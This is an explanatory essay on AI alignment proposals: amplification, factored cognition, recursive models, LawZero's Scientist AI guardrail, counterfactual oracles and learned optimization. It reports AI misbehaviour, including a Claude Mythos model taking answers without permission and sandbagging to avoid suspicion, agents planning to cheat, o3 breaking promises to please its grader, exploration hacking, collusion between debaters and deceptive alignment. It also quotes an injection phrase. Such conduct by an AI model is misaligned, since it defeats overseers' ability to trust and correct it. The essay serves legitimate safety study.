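It is hard to say how much such a tree could achieve. The same commenter asked about one with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the tree were slightly more powerful, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. In the idealised theory, an unlimited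 tree of fast, faultless people can solve the same PSPACE problems as debate, but that result assumes that no one is limited by how much they can learn in a day.

### The safety argument

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed, describes his goal as AI assistants of any power that can compete with unsafe alternatives and only try to help their operators. The argument that amplification could produce them works like a proof by induction:

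1. The person is trustworthy.
2. If X is trustworthy, a team made up of the person and copies of X is trustworthy too.
3. If the team is trustworthy, a new model trained to imitate it is trustworthy too.

If all three premises hold, every model in the series is trustworthy, however capable. Developers also never have to control a model far more capable than any system they trust, because the team that trains each model is slightly more capable than the model was before that round of training.

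Critics doubt the first premise because the person's situation would be strange. Training needs many examples, so each person might work for only ten minutes or a day on a fragment of a problem, without knowing what it is for. Someone who behaves well in ordinary life may not do so under those conditions. Some participants in online discussions of the method also doubted that people are reliable even by their own standards, since most people who suddenly gained enormous power might do terrible damage by accident.

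Supporters can reply that the method doesn't need good rulers, only that each person and each copy put all their effort into the question in front of them, and that all messages between them be in plain English that the operators can read. Developers could also train the participants or use a small group in place of one person. This makes the first premise much easier to satisfy, but more now depends on the second, because people who honestly answer narrow questions can still contribute to a harmful plan.

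### Whether a team inherits its members' values

In 2018 Yudkowsky challenged the second premise with a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's version, a person who speaks only English follows rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that the system as a whole understands Chinese, though the person still cannot understand a word. Yudkowsky suggested that a group of kind people could similarly carry out the steps of a harmful computer program by hand. None of them would know what the program did, so their kindness would have no effect on it.

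Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether a tree of people who know only arithmetic, and can just about learn algebra in a day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could see them doing it only by following an algorithm that did the understanding for them, in which case nobody in the tree could tell whether the invention was being used for good or evil.

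Christiano replied that he does not assume trustworthy parts always make a trustworthy whole. He thinks systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever wins people's approval. He wants to start with agents that don't optimise in these ways and combine them so that they gain ability without starting to do so. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still collectively carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. The two men disagreed about whether people can split up difficult thinking without this happening, and Christiano hoped experiments would settle the question.

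John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has described how a harmful search could start by accident. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, whether or not they are true.

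Hubinger hopes developers can prevent this by controlling how the people in the tree work. For example, they could tell everyone to discard any reply that doesn't answer the question. But that rule would also block useful warnings, such as a message that the original question rests on a mistake. To let honest warnings through and keep manipulation out, people would have to distinguish between the two, which people in the debate experiments often failed to do.

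### Whether a copy inherits the team's values

Yudkowsky found the third premise the most interesting part of the proposal. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, which is not true of a system trained to win that person's approval. But he thought exact imitation was harder to achieve than superhuman skill. Building a Go program that beats the Japanese master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars can't distinguish from his. A system that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

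The safety of an imperfect imitation depends on how it differs from the original. A copy that is slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely looks the same to a human inspector could differ in any way the inspector can't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to ordering a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to check that it solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals.

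Christiano agreed that nobody should rely on perfect imitation. As safeguards, he proposed that the more capable team examine the new model's reasoning for signs of harmful intent and that developers search for situations in which the model might behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

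In Hubinger's version, the team uses interpretability tools to inspect the model each time it becomes the target for a new round of imitation. The team is always at least as strong as the systems the model has learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than those systems if it learns a more compact way to do the same work, which it must do for the method to be practical. A model that developed its own goals during distillation might then be able to hide them from the team. In the 2026 audits, tools that read a model's activity found a planted objective in at most 15% of attempts, so this safeguard is not yet strong enough for the method to rely on.

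### Mistakes that build up

Amplification could also fail through ordinary mistakes. If an answer depends on 64 steps and each is right 99% of the time, all of them will be right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in 2018. The team was slightly less accurate at one level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. X was then less accurate than the team because it was only imitating the team.

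H can catch some errors. In the experiment, H answered with a question mark when X's replies contradicted each other, so X did not learn from a guess. H could also put each question to three copies of X and take the majority answer. If the copies made mistakes independently, each step would be right 99.97% of the time, and all 64 steps would be right 98% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

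Christiano expects imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", but his broader answer is that these mistakes should make the system less useful without making it hostile. This is reassuring if X gets construction costs wrong, but less so if it slightly misjudges how much risk the city would accept, because the next model learns from answers that already contain the misjudgment and nothing in the process corrects it.

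### Whether hard problems can be split

Even a perfectly trustworthy tree would be of little use if people couldn't split hard problems into parts that others can solve separately. Factored cognition is the idea that they can. Each part must make sense to someone who knows nothing about the rest, which ordinary teamwork doesn't require.

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing problems into parts, and that anyone who has worked at a technology company should know it. Production lines work because somebody has found a good way to divide the labour and everyone can keep using it, but people rarely find such divisions for new problems. A method for making AI safe would need them for nearly every problem, since one part that can't be divided can ruin the whole answer. Wentworth called the piece a one-sided rant, but others recognised what it described. One engineer recalled that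 the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, or to realise that the customer needed something different. Ten people could manage such a project because they explained things to each other constantly. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

Hubinger raises a similar doubt about problems that take a flash of insight to solve. If one person has to see how several facts fit together, giving each fact to a different person may prevent the insight.

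Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that copies of a model have advantages over employees. They have no office politics, and once developers have found a good way for them to cooperate, every copy can use it, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. The team would also be much larger than a company, since 100 rounds of training with two subquestions per question would approximate 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he had seen many coordination problems even in startups of about 20 people who were honestly trying to help each other.

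A story from the same discussion supports him. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of housemates who trusted each other completely still spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They had the same goals, but none of them knew how much an outing was worth to the others. They solved the problem by charging themselves a small tax on every activity, in proportion to its risk of infection.

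Copies that share a goal therefore avoid one source of waste, but they still have to explain things to each other. A tree of copies could work with far more waste than a company can, provided that running each copy takes little compute. But Christiano himself thought that a method even ten times slower than its competitors would have almost no chance. Distillation is supposed to solve this by training a single model to quickly give the answers that a whole team would produce. The distilled model may also be better at insight, because it can treat a problem as a whole. However, it learns from the team's answers, so if no team ever has a particular insight, the model has no example of it to learn from.

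### Tests with people

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tried the idea with programmers in late 2018. Each person worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone new. The programmers solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes spent all ten minutes reading the notes, which could run to ten pages. The work went best when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because a newcomer could understand that task without knowing the rest of the problem.

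Wentworth heard from a participant that one person would often ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone, and he took the experiment as confirmation of his view. The evidence is weaker than that, because people worked in a line rather than a tree and had little time to develop a good system. One of those involved also said it was unclear whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

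In a second experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could check an argument if each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations that might undermine each step. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

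Without an argument, the judges did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose how to combine the ratings after seeing the results, and two other reasonable methods gave 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The errors show what people miss when nobody sees the whole text. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, seemed to fit quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation did. Ought thought longer arguments and written rebuttals would help, but tested neither. The experiment covered only the checking of arguments that experts had already split up, which is presumably easier than splitting up a new problem.

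### Models that call themselves

In 2021 OpenAI used a similar approach to summarise books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as those written by people, though most were clearly worse. Books suit the method because they already come in parts, but the summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that becomes important later.

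Later methods can leave the division of a text to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores a long prompt outside the model. The model then writes code to search the prompt, split it and call copies of itself on the pieces. This worked on inputs more than ten times longer than the model could normally read. On four kinds of task with long texts, GPT-5 typically did 26% better this way than when it repeatedly condensed the text, and 13% better than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, at a similar cost. It did 130% better than with another method that let the model write code and call copies of itself, so access to copies does not by itself explain the gains.

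Models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, and splitting the input keeps each call short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, beat GPT-5 on difficult long-input tests when GPT-5-mini could call itself and GPT-5 could not. Copies of a weaker model can therefore outperform a stronger model working alone, at least when the task is hard because the input is long.

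The same technique can help with long chains of reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that writes a subquestion between special markers to start a new copy of itself, which sees only that subquestion. When the copy finishes, its answer is added to the original text and its working is discarded. This is close to HCH, with a model in place of Hugh.

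*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve has a decomposition of this kind. If each copy can hold an amount S of text, the system can carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with S. A model that keeps all its work in one place would need exponentially more room. For example, a puzzle with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion combinations. A recursive model can try "yes" for the first choice, ask a copy whether any combination of the other 29 works, keep only the answer, and then try "no". Each copy reads only a little text, but the whole search may take a billion calls.

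Wentworth was asking whether people can find useful ways to split a problem. This theorem shows only that some way exists, so it does not refute him. The split it guarantees may amount to carrying out a long computation one small step at a time. Yudkowsky worried about this situation, in which every team member does a simple job correctly but none understands the result.

Much larger teams of agents now work on research problems. *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Many copies can clearly achieve more than one when a proof checker grades the result. But the checker would have rejected a faulty proof regardless of the agents' goals, so their success does not show whether good values survive when copies work together. Cooperation can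 also go wrong, as it did when OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to plan how to cheat.

None of these studies tests the full method. In the studies of recursive models, the model splits the problem and no person sets the standard. The researchers mostly compared answers with known solutions, while amplification is meant for questions without known solutions. Nobody has yet put a model through many rounds of amplification and distillation on such questions and then checked whether its values had changed.

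### Independent copies and opposing advocates

Debate and amplification both reduce a hard question to easier ones. A debater answers the easier ones while defending a position on the original question, whereas the independent copies in amplification have no position to defend and may not be shown the original question.

In the earlier debate over how many primes are below 1,000, Alice claimed 169 and Bob traced her lie to a single number. With amplification, H asks one copy to count the primes below 500 and another to count the rest, then adds their answers, 95 and 73, to get 168. Neither copy gains anything by lying. But if the second copy mistakenly answers 74, H will report 169, because nobody has the job of finding the error. H could give a third copy that job, and unlike the trained critics in the debate experiments, which invented faults, it would have no reason to do so.

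Amplification also differs from debate in needing each copy to be honest from the start, since no opponent would challenge a copy that misled H. Debate can in theory produce honest answers even from models trained only to win, as long as they are evenly matched and the judge is good enough.

This contrast is clearest when X imitates the team. Developers could instead have H rate X's answers, with help from other copies of X, and train X to get high ratings. X would then gain from any persuasive mistake that H missed, much as a dishonest debater would, but with no opponent to expose it. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano guessed that this version could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, while the imitation version probably could not. If he is right, developers will be under pressure to give up the imitation version, which the safety argument fits best.

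## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

Amplification requires every copy to be honest from the start, and debate relies on an opponent to expose lies. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want to train a system that has no reason to lie. The core of their design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns a 5% probability to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

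The design depends on a distinction between predicting events and steering them. Suppose someone asks whether a con man will talk a pensioner out of her savings. To answer well, the predictor has to model the con man's lies, but it doesn't have to deceive anyone. It would be steering events if it estimated the chance at 70% but answered 10% because the lower figure would stop her family from stepping in. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers, right or wrong, depend only on the evidence and its starting assumptions, not on the effects of giving them.

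### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn to continue text as its authors would, but those authors had their own purposes and some of what they wrote was false. LawZero therefore proposes to rewrite the training data first, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record that it said so is true even though the claim is false.

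During training, the truth of each claim is an unknown that may help explain why someone made it. Users then ask questions in the format reserved for facts, so the answer is the probability that a claim is true rather than the probability that someone would make it.

Suppose a drug company announces that its new drug works. The company's record suggests that it makes such announcements for 95% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. Before the announcement, the drug had a 30% chance of working. Bayes' rule gives

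P(works | announcement) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The announcement barely changes the probability that the drug works, because the company would probably have made it even if the drug were ineffective. A system that had only learned to imitate the company would instead estimate how likely the company is to call the drug effective, which is 84.5%. A thousand websites that copy the announcement add no evidence. An independent trial would find a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the trial finds a benefit, the probability that the drug works rises to 80%.

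All this depends on sorting the data correctly. If the company's claim were entered as a fact, the predictor would learn to treat it as certain that the drug works. Bengio and colleagues describe what the sorting must achieve but do not yet provide a finished method.

### Averaging over explanations

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from applying Bayes' rule to whole theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions, and the training data then raise or lower it. If two theories are equally probable, and a pesticide has a 40% chance of killing bees under one and no chance under the other, the right answer is 20%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory and produce an answer of 40% or 0%.

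Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a second component, the generator, proposes a few statements that might matter, and the predictor estimates their probabilities. If the question is whether a new drug is toxic, the generator might propose that the drug blocks a liver enzyme. Suppose the predictor gives this a 30% chance, and puts the risk of toxicity at 80% if the drug blocks the enzyme and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of toxicity is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. People can read the proposed statements and see how each affected the result.

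Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral predictor evaluates them before they can have any effect. But the predictor cannot evaluate a danger that the generator leaves out. One rule partly addresses this gap. Whenever the data record that somebody made a claim, the generator has to include, as one possible explanation, that the claim is true. The rule does not help with dangers that nobody has written about.

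### Training without feedback from consequences

Suppose a bank uses a predictor to forecast which customers will default on their loans, and the developers keep whichever version earns the bank the most money. One version might earn more because its forecasts frighten customers into buying expensive insurance. The developers' choice would favour that version, even though nobody asked for a predictor that frightens customers.

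Under consequence invariance, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers, or for what anyone expects to happen. They can record later events and add them to the data for a new round of training, but only as evidence about the world. The predictor can also learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it gains nothing from bringing them about.

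Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance mathematically by relabelling possible futures. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step and published forecasts can influence it. Swapping "up" and "down" throughout the future turns any predictor into its mirror image. If the swap leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor must be identical to its mirror image. It therefore can't push the number towards +5 from every position, because its mirror image would push towards −5. It could still push towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the definition doesn't rule out all steering.

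A real network will make lopsided mistakes, so it will fail this test. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training process treat a predictor and its mirror image alike, and they concede that even this is hard to verify from the predictor's answers.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. Similarly, a footballer who wants to predict a match correctly can forecast that his own team will lose and then play badly. An oracle can't intervene directly like this, but its forecasts can change what happens because people act on them.

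Suppose that publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes the event happen with that probability, so an event forecast at 60% happens 60% of the time. Every forecast in that range is then correct, but the expected squared error of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.19 at 25% or 75%. If developers rewarded the predictor for accuracy after publication, it would learn to avoid 50%, and its choice between 25% and 75% would determine the event's probability.

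Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle:

1. The oracle writes its forecast, and a random process decides whether anyone will ever read it.
2. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.
3. Occasionally nobody reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

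The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if nobody reads the forecast and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the forecast, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle is scored only when its forecast has no readers to influence, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it.

A predictor trained this way is less accurate when people read its forecasts. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company would make a profit of 6 without a forecast. If investors and customers read a forecast of o, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 imaginary companies of this kind. Its error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for forecasts that people read.

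The method also needs questions that an automatic system can check later. If nobody tests a treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden, the oracle has no incentive to predict correctly whether the treatment works. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may predict what happens after they read the second oracle's answer.

LawZero uses counterfactual questions differently, by having the predictor estimate what the profit would be if the published forecast were 6, 8, 10 and so on. Ordinary code then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication. In the example, this means solving o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5. No feedback from the published forecast reaches the predictor. If several forecasts would come true, the code chooses one by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge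 that getting accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem.

Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a city will cancel a festival if the forecast risk of a crush is above 50%, and the real risk is 90% if the festival goes ahead. Any forecast above 50% leads to cancellation and turns out too high, while a forecast of 50% or less lets the festival go ahead and is far too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could pick the forecast with the smallest gap between prediction and result. Here that would be 50%, which would let the festival go ahead despite the 90% risk, so the code would need another rule that puts safety first.

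### The predictor as a guardrail

LawZero wants to use the predictor to check the outputs of other AI systems, and its own answers too, before anyone acts on them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a monitor that would block an agent's harmful actions. For its own answers, the guardrail compares two probabilities of harm, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it:

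r = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If r reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%, so the user gets no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, r would be about 3.75, meaning the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42. This scale is also sensitive to changes in very small risks, such as a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000.

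For an agent, the comparison is between its proposed action and a safe default. The default can be hard to choose because doing nothing may also be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway. Risks too small to cause alarm individually can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the effects add, the risk rises from 0.1% to about 13%.

Bengio and colleagues expect the rewritten data to help protect against attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives only a record that somebody wrote them. However, an attacker could still target the system that does the rewriting.

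### The formal argument of 2026

In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published an argument that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Causing the harm takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones.
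2. Among randomly initialised predictors with similar training error, few make the particular errors required.
3. Training doesn't greatly increase their share, because nothing in it rewards causing harm.

They illustrate the first two with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to make 100 damaging remarks to each, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of predictors would wrongly pass any given remark, and these mistakes were independent, the share passing all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

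The theorem combines the second and third premises. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, in any group with similar training error. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short. After training, no group can have a dangerous share above C × R, so the average over all groups can't either.

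Showing that C and R are small is difficult. The chatbot calculation treats the 10,000 mistakes as independent, but a single misunderstanding could cause all of them. If one predictor in 100 had learned that flattery is harmless, the share of dangerous predictors might be close to 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors have little effect on the training error. They therefore require enough questions about safety in training. A predictor that was wrong about flattery would then have a higher training error, but it might still be common among predictors with that error.

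R is also hard to measure for accurate networks, where it matters most. It describes randomly initialised networks, and almost none of those predict well, so nobody can collect a sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, and propose training many predictors, grouping them by error and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

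The safety case also assumes that the prior and the data do not favour harmful outcomes, and that a perfect predictor would be safe with the guardrail in place. For readers who reject the third premise, Bengio and colleagues offer the weaker result that, with enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This gives developers little assurance, because any predictor they deploy will only approximate the posterior.

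The argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, agents built on the predictor, attacks through carefully designed questions, or the interaction of several predictors. It also defines safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. If a new chemical is toxic but nothing in the data suggests it, an honest predictor will underestimate the danger, and this does not count as a failure under the theorem.

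### Objections and replies

The guarantee covers only the predictor, but people would use the predictor inside a larger system of code, called scaffolding, which can turn it into an agent. LawZero's reply is to keep any goals in that code, where people can inspect them. This is a good answer when the code searches a database and passes the results to the predictor. But the design also allows the code to call an ordinary AI agent for ideas, and the answer is much weaker in that case because nobody can read that agent's goals in the code. Safety would then depend on how well the guardrail judged the agent's proposals.

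Podcast host Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would answer the complaint that people want agents, but the June 2026 argument leaves such agents to future work.

Critics also point out that nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues reply that an approximation is enough if developers leave a margin for error. If the highest acceptable risk is 5% and the predictor's estimates may be off by up to three percentage points, the guardrail should block anything above 2%. It will then block some harmless actions, but that is usually less harmful than allowing a dangerous one.

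But developers need to know how large the errors are to set the margin. The paper assumes that the errors shrink on most questions that come up in use, but allows that the predictor may remain overconfident on rare ones. An agent trying to get past the guardrail could find those rare questions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, and an agent makes 10,000 independent harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

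The design also faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the earlier example of the museum painting, LawZero's data would record that a guard reported seeing the painting, without stating whether it was there. This removes the false labels that could mislead a probe, but the predictor still has to learn that "the painting is in the museum" refers to the painting and not to what a careful investigator would conclude. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact about the painting can explain the guard's report, the footage and a later insurance claim more simply than separate accounts of each, but they treat this as an assumption to test. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepts that the design does not fully solve the problem, but argues that the system might withhold knowledge without lying. A guardrail that withholds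 its knowledge that an action will cause harm can be just as dangerous as one that lies about it.

### Evidence so far

The 2026 argument comes with no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues say empirical work on each component is under way. Armstrong and O'Rourke's test with imaginary companies is relevant to self-fulfilling forecasts, but their network had one hidden layer and no model of the world.

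Bengio and colleagues suggest tests that would not require a complete Scientist AI. Researchers could ask both whether a claim is true and whether somebody said it, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question to see whether the probability stays the same.

Researchers could also train an existing language model further on rewritten data and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. This could provide evidence about the data and the training target, but it would not test the whole safety argument, because an existing model has already learned to imitate people who were pursuing goals. LawZero plans to start from a randomly initialised network instead.

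## Whether goals can form in a system not meant to have them

A network with random weights has no goals, but training could give it one that nobody intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how this might happen. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights, and the network it produces might be one too. Their argument has four premises:

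1. Training favours weights that perform well, however they do it.
2. On some tasks, a network performs better if it searches for good outputs itself.
3. The objective that guides this search can differ from the training objective and still earn good scores.
4. A network that understands its training may comply only while training can still change it.

### Whether training would produce a search

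The best objection to the first premise is that training improves the weights in small steps rather than picking the best of all possible networks, and half of a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues accept that training might therefore never reach a network that searches, even if such a network would score very well, but they expect this to be less of an obstacle in larger networks.

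The second premise is false for simple tasks. A few fixed rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by searching. To show why varied tasks are different, Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model in which training chooses x to maximise

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total amount of optimization that training can do, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, and x is the amount of searching the network itself does in each situation. Building that ability uses up f(x) of P. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which raises the result only from 500 to 500.5. With 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, which raises the result from 25 to 35.

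Hubinger and colleagues also thought that networks would be more likely to search if they could store intermediate results. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can now do this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a learned optimizer can appear in any flexible model trained in the usual way, including one that predicts the next word. To predict what people will do, a network may need something like their planning, which it could then reuse. Checking whether this has happened is hard because researchers have no precise general definition of an optimizer.

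### Whether the goal would be the right one

Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The program might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward during training. If the developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might navigate skilfully to the furniture.

Wrong goals can also take less computation to pursue than the intended ones. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that an injured toe slightly reduces the chance of having children 20 years later.

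A strong objection to this comparison with evolution is that early humans could not have learned about genes from anything they saw, whereas a language model reads a great deal about what its developers want. The intended goal may therefore be fairly easy for it to learn. Hubinger and colleagues recognise this difference and offer evolution only as an illustration. But a network can represent what developers want without pursuing it, and their fourth premise concerns such a network.

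### Whether a model would pretend

In a toy example, a robot moves on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and the developers can change its goal only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it can reach B on the other three trips, so it does better by pretending to share their goal.

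Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It has three conditions: the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of change to end. The robot in the example meets all three by assumption.

For real models, the first condition is the most doubtful. Ordinary training scores a model on its current task, and it is unclear why this would produce a goal about what happens several updates later. Hubinger and colleagues don't know when it would, but they think it most likely when the task itself requires planning across episodes, as long-running work by agents may.

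### Evidence of unintended goals

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were sure that no existing system contained a dangerous optimizer. Researchers can now test more capable models for unintended goals, though they still can't easily tell whether a model is internally searching through options.

The most informative test is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers tested whether the model was pursuing what its developers intended or the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. To separate these two goals, which usually coincide, they trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.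 They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In tests of coding style, too, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers as training went on, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

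This supports the third premise, because training strengthened a goal that differs from the intended one. It is weaker evidence about the fourth because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, their measure does not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. They also report a case closer to pretence, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, since a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

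*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers the less alarming explanation that, in some results of this kind, models act out the misbehaviour researchers seem to be looking for. This fits contrived scenarios better than it fits the o3 experiment, where the result depended on a difference between two otherwise matched copies.

### Collusion between debaters

Debate allows its models to be optimizers. It trains them to find whatever statements will win, and relies on their opposing interests to keep them honest. If one debater's reward is 0.7, the other's is 0.3, so any deal that gives one more gives the other less. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

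Debaters compete for a fixed total reward, but they may also have goals that they can both satisfy. Suppose Bob can raise his reward from 0.3 to 0.9 by pointing out a security hole in Alice's code. If he cares only about reward, he will point it out. But Alice and Bob are usually copies of one network, so an unintended goal in one is probably in both. If each values keeping the hole as much as 1 unit of reward, silence is worth 1.3 to Bob (0.3 in reward plus 1 for the hole), while speaking up is worth 0.9. Alice also does better if the hole stays, so neither debater tells the judge about it.

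Training works against collusion, because whenever Bob speaks up, he earns more reward and becomes more likely to do so again. Collusion can therefore last only if Bob never tries speaking up, which is the problem of exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to underperform in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Current frontier models can also reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training, but this is far from showing that they would hold back unprompted for thousands of training steps.

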